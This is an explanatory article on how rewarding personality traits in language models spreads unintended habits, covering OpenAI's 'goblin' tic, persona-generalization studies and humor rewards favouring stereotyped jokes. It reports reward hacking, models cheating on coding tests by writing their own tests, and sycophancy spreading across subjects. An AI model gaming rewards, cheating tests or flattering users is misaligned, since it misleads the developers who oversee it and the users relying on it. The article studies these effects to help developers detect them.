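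These pairs also teach the model what to sound like, but not when to sound that way. As with bluntness, a developer could teach this by labeling the sarcastic answer as preferred in casual conversation and the plain one as preferred when the user is grieving.

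## What else changes when a trait is rewarded?

Rewarding a trait can change answers in which nobody asked for it. It can also affect other traits, as when training models to be warm made them less accurate. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that a reward for playfulness had led ChatGPT to mention goblins frequently. Other researchers have studied whether such habits spread beyond the contexts developers intended, and whether choosing the funniest joke also means choosing a more offensive one.

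### ChatGPT's goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

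Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy preset. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, not mentions of goblins, but a creature metaphor was apparently an easy way to get a higher score.

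Training applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instruction. But OpenAI found that, over the course of training, the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that instruction. The formula for the RLHF optimum doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely in one setting can also make them more likely in others.

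The same relative increase is easy to miss where the word was rare. Suppose mentions rise tenfold in both settings, from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of ordinary ones. A test of 500 ordinary answers would still contain only 0.5 mentions on average.

Reusing the model's answers as training data can then spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin".
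3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers include some of those answers in the examples for SFT.
5. Imitating the examples makes the word more likely still.

From the fourth step on, the habit can continue without the reward. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

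Mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

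For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the habit.

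Other verbal tics may have other causes. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a research review, describes the mechanism behind overused words in scientific writing as unsettled.

### Playful on instruction, but not on purpose

The Nerdy instruction asks for playful language, so a goblin in a Nerdy answer can meet the first condition for a deliberate trait, that it appears when called for. The habit clearly fails the second condition, that the trait doesn't appear otherwise, because a third of the mentions came from answers without the instruction.

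The third condition, that the trait doesn't lower the quality of the answer, is harder to judge. The problem never showed up as a drop in evaluation scores. The complaints about overfamiliarity suggest that some users found the answers worse, but those complaints were about the model's manner in general.

Even with the Nerdy preset, the model's playfulness was poor. A creature metaphor is unexpected the first time, but a user who sees goblins in answers about tax, gardening and Python soon expects them. The reward increased one feature of a playful style without making the model better at choosing when to use it.

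### Keeping a habit where it belongs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblins in small models to find out when such a habit spreads. They instructed Qwen3-4B to be nerdy and always mention a goblin, then had it answer thousands of ordinary requests. They used SFT to train models on those answers. For some training runs they used no system prompt, and for others they used one that assigned a persona but did not mention goblins.

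The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models trained only with a persona prompt mentioned goblins mostly when that prompt was present. This also held for a prompt made from the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instruction, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with the prompt than without it. But if the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, later persona training strengthened it both with and without the persona prompt.

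That pattern fits the later part of OpenAI's feedback loop, in which rewarded answers become ordinary SFT examples. It fits the earlier part less well, since OpenAI saw the words increase outside the Nerdy setting during reinforcement learning. The two findings may differ less than they seem to, because a rate of 0.4%, which looks negligible in a table, would mean stray mentions of goblins in 4,000 of every million answers.

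Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences a model's answers under every system prompt. The effects of training that changes this persona should therefore spread to other prompts, while the effects of training under a very different persona should stay local. To test this, they trained 120 models on four habits: mentioning goblins, short reasoning, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. Before each run, they measured how far the system prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed with its prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could use this distance to compare two prompts, but not to calculate how often a habit will appear under other prompts.

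They also found a way to confine the habit, by adding a second term to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss with the training prompt + KL(π_start ‖ π) with no system prompt

Here π_start is the model before training and π is the model in training. The usual KL penalty in RLHF limits change on the prompts where developers want the model to change, whereas this one limits change on prompts where they want it to stay the same. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% of answers with other prompts. With this penalty added, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%.

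The reinforcement learning version of the penalty may be too strong for a trait that developers want. Zhao and colleagues tried it on coding problems where the model could cheat by writing its own test. Cheating fell from 49.8% to 0.2% even with the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply directly. They suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model happens to try, and that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating. If the same penalty were applied to humor, it might stop a model from ever discovering a good joke, even under a playful prompt.

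### Forecasting the spread from one subject to another

A habit can also spread between subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used SFT to train five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers about a single subject, such as medicine. In some runs the answers contained unsafe advice, and in others they affirmed users' false beliefs. A model judge then counted how often the trained models showed the same habit on that subject and on others, such as cooking or sports.

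For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the rate of the behavior on the trained subject and q is the rate on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If a is −1 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time is predicted to give unsafe cooking advice 16% of the time. The predicted cooking rate rises to 31% when the medical rate is 84%, and to about 50% when the medical rate is 98%.

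Most models shared nearly the same line, regardless of learning rate or training length. Gentler training therefore reduced the spread mainly by teaching less of the behavior. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Some predictions were much worse. For models trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope b was 0.16 in OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the others.

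How much unsafe advice spread to other subjects depended on which layers the training changed. For models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the line relating the two rates of unsafe advice had a slope of 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Once a model had learned the behavior well, training the last layers produced less spread for the same rate of unsafe advice on the original subject.

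Sycophancy spread almost completely across subjects. A model that agreed with 80% of false beliefs about law agreed with roughly 80% of those about sport or finance, and which layers the training had changed made little difference. The format of the prompts may partly explain the spread. In the published examples from law and medicine, users give their name and then state a belief, so a model could learn to agree with anyone who writes that way.

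The method can forecast how far a behavior will spread only for subjects that the developer has already measured in other models. It would miss a subject that nobody thought to test, and the goblins first appeared where nobody was counting them. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't use preference training or train playful or blunt personas. If contrariness spreads as easily as sycophancy does, training a model to be blunt in code reviews could make it raise needless objections in conversations about health, but that is untested.

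### Funnier jokes and more offensive ones

A reward for humor can also change what the jokes are about. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six open models from the OLMo 2, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They took 10,000 Reddit jokes that relied on stereotypes, removed the punchlines and kept only the set-ups that were neutral on their own. Each model wrote five new punchlines for each set-up.

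This study optimized for humor without training any model. It selected whichever of the five jokes scored highest on a model that predicts Reddit upvotes. A separate language model rated the jokes for stereotypes and toxicity on three-point scales. The table gives the average humor score of the selected jokes.

| | None | Mild or subtle | Strong or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 0.834 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
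| Toxicity | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.900 |

Strongly stereotyped jokes scored about 7% higher than jokes without stereotypes, and severely toxic jokes scored about 7% higher than harmless ones. The abstract reports gains of 10% to 21%, which are closer to the largest increases in single models. The link between stereotypes and scores also varied by subject. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780 and jokes with racial stereotypes averaged 0.612, compared with 0.669 for jokes that mentioned no such group.

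Dogra and colleagues argue that the comparison suggests a causal effect, because all five punchlines share a set-up. But the averages include only the winning punchline for each set-up, so they mostly compare jokes with different set-ups. The averages show that high-scoring jokes were more often offensive, but they don't measure how much the selection increased offensiveness.

Reinforcement learning could turn a small advantage like this into a large one. Suppose a developer used this score as the reward at β = 0.05, and a stereotyped joke scored 0.057 higher than an otherwise equal one. The optimal policy would multiply the stereotyped joke's odds by exp(0.057/0.05) ≈ 3.1, so an even split between the two jokes would become 76 to 24.

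A language model that rated the jokes' humor also tended to rate stereotyped and toxic jokes as funnier. It called 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. It gave the same rating to 83% of severely toxic jokes, 91% of mildly toxic ones and 62% of non-toxic ones. However, it rated most jokes in every group hilarious, and humor correlated only weakly with stereotypes (about 0.10) and toxicity (about 0.21).

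Instructions changed the jokes' content only modestly. Telling OLMo 2 13B to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced the share of stereotyped jokes from 61% to 52% and of toxic ones from 48% to 46%. Asking the models to imitate famous comedians raised toxicity by about 5 percentage points on average. The rates are high partly because all the set-ups came from jokes that originally ended in a stereotype.

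In the OLMo models, strongly stereotyped punchlines were more predictable than punchlines without stereotypes, with an average surprisal per token of 2.76 compared with 2.83. In the other three models, they were less predictable, with an average of 2.75 compared with 2.65.

### Do people find offensive jokes funnier?

To include human judgments, Dogra and colleagues used an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model rewrote serious news headlines as satire and people said whether the results were funny. The table shows the share of headlines that contained stereotypes, according to a model judge.

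| Satire by | Headlines people found funny | Headlines people found unfunny |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% |

All three differences are in the same direction, but the percentages imply groups of only 34 to 65 headlines. Across the three comparisons, about 25 of 117 funny headlines contained stereotypes, compared with 21 of 158 unfunny ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

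We can learn almost nothing from the toxicity ratings. The judge called about 85% of the funny headlines toxic and 84% of the unfunny ones. It also called more than 80% of the original news headlines toxic, so it was probably reacting to grim subjects rather than offensive jokes.

A much larger set of human ratings points in the opposite direction. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 121,622 ratings in which Americans scored 6,918 short texts for funniness and offense. Texts that raters found more offensive were slightly less funny to them, with a correlation of −0.13 for general offense and −0.19 for offense they felt personally or on someone else's behalf. General offense had almost no relationship with funniness among men. The negative correlation was stronger among women and grew with age.

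A stereotyped joke doesn't necessarily offend, since a reader may enjoy it without noticing or minding the stereotype. Still, these ratings don't support the idea that offending people generally makes a joke funnier.

Model judges choose some kinds of offensive joke more often than people do, and others less often. In *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026), five models played nearly 5,000 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately rude party game, by choosing the funniest of ten cards. Four of the five chose jokes about bodies in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for human players, and they also chose sexual jokes more often than people did. But all five chose jokes about identity less often, in 3% to 5% of rounds compared with 10% for people. The models matched the human choice in only 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

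A judge may also rate a joke differently when asked how acceptable it is. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people and two model judges all gave lower acceptance scores to jokes that privileged speakers aimed at marginalized listeners. On a five-point scale, scores dropped by 0.78 for people, 1.16 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for a Llama model.

The preference for stereotyped jokes is clearest in the automatic judges that Dogra and colleagues used. One of them was trained on Reddit votes, so it may reflect a real audience's taste, though not necessarily that of people who use chat assistants.

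### What a developer would have to watch

The reward can favor a word or theme before the model picks up the habit, so it is the first thing to check. OpenAI's audit compared scores for answers with and without words that people had already noticed. A developer could run the same comparison on every common word before training starts. With 10,000 words, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 500 by chance, so someone would have to read the answers behind the largest differences.

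During training, the developer would compare the model with its predecessor in settings where nobody has asked for the trait. For playfulness, the developer would count jokes and recurring words in ordinary answers, using samples large enough to catch rare ones. For bluntness, the developer would count objections to true claims and harsh replies to users who asked for tact. Both counts should cover subjects that the training left out.

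Jokes also need a separate check for offensive content, because humor scores can rise as jokes become more offensive. One detector isn't enough, since detectors can disagree. A specialized classifier flagged 71% of a set of jokes as toxic, while the language model that Dogra and colleagues used flagged 35% of the same set. Running a detector on harmless text first would show how often it wrongly flags text as toxic.

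Finally, the developer would need a record of which training examples earlier models wrote and what instructions those models had been given. After the developer retires a preset, old answers in its style may still be in the next model's training data.
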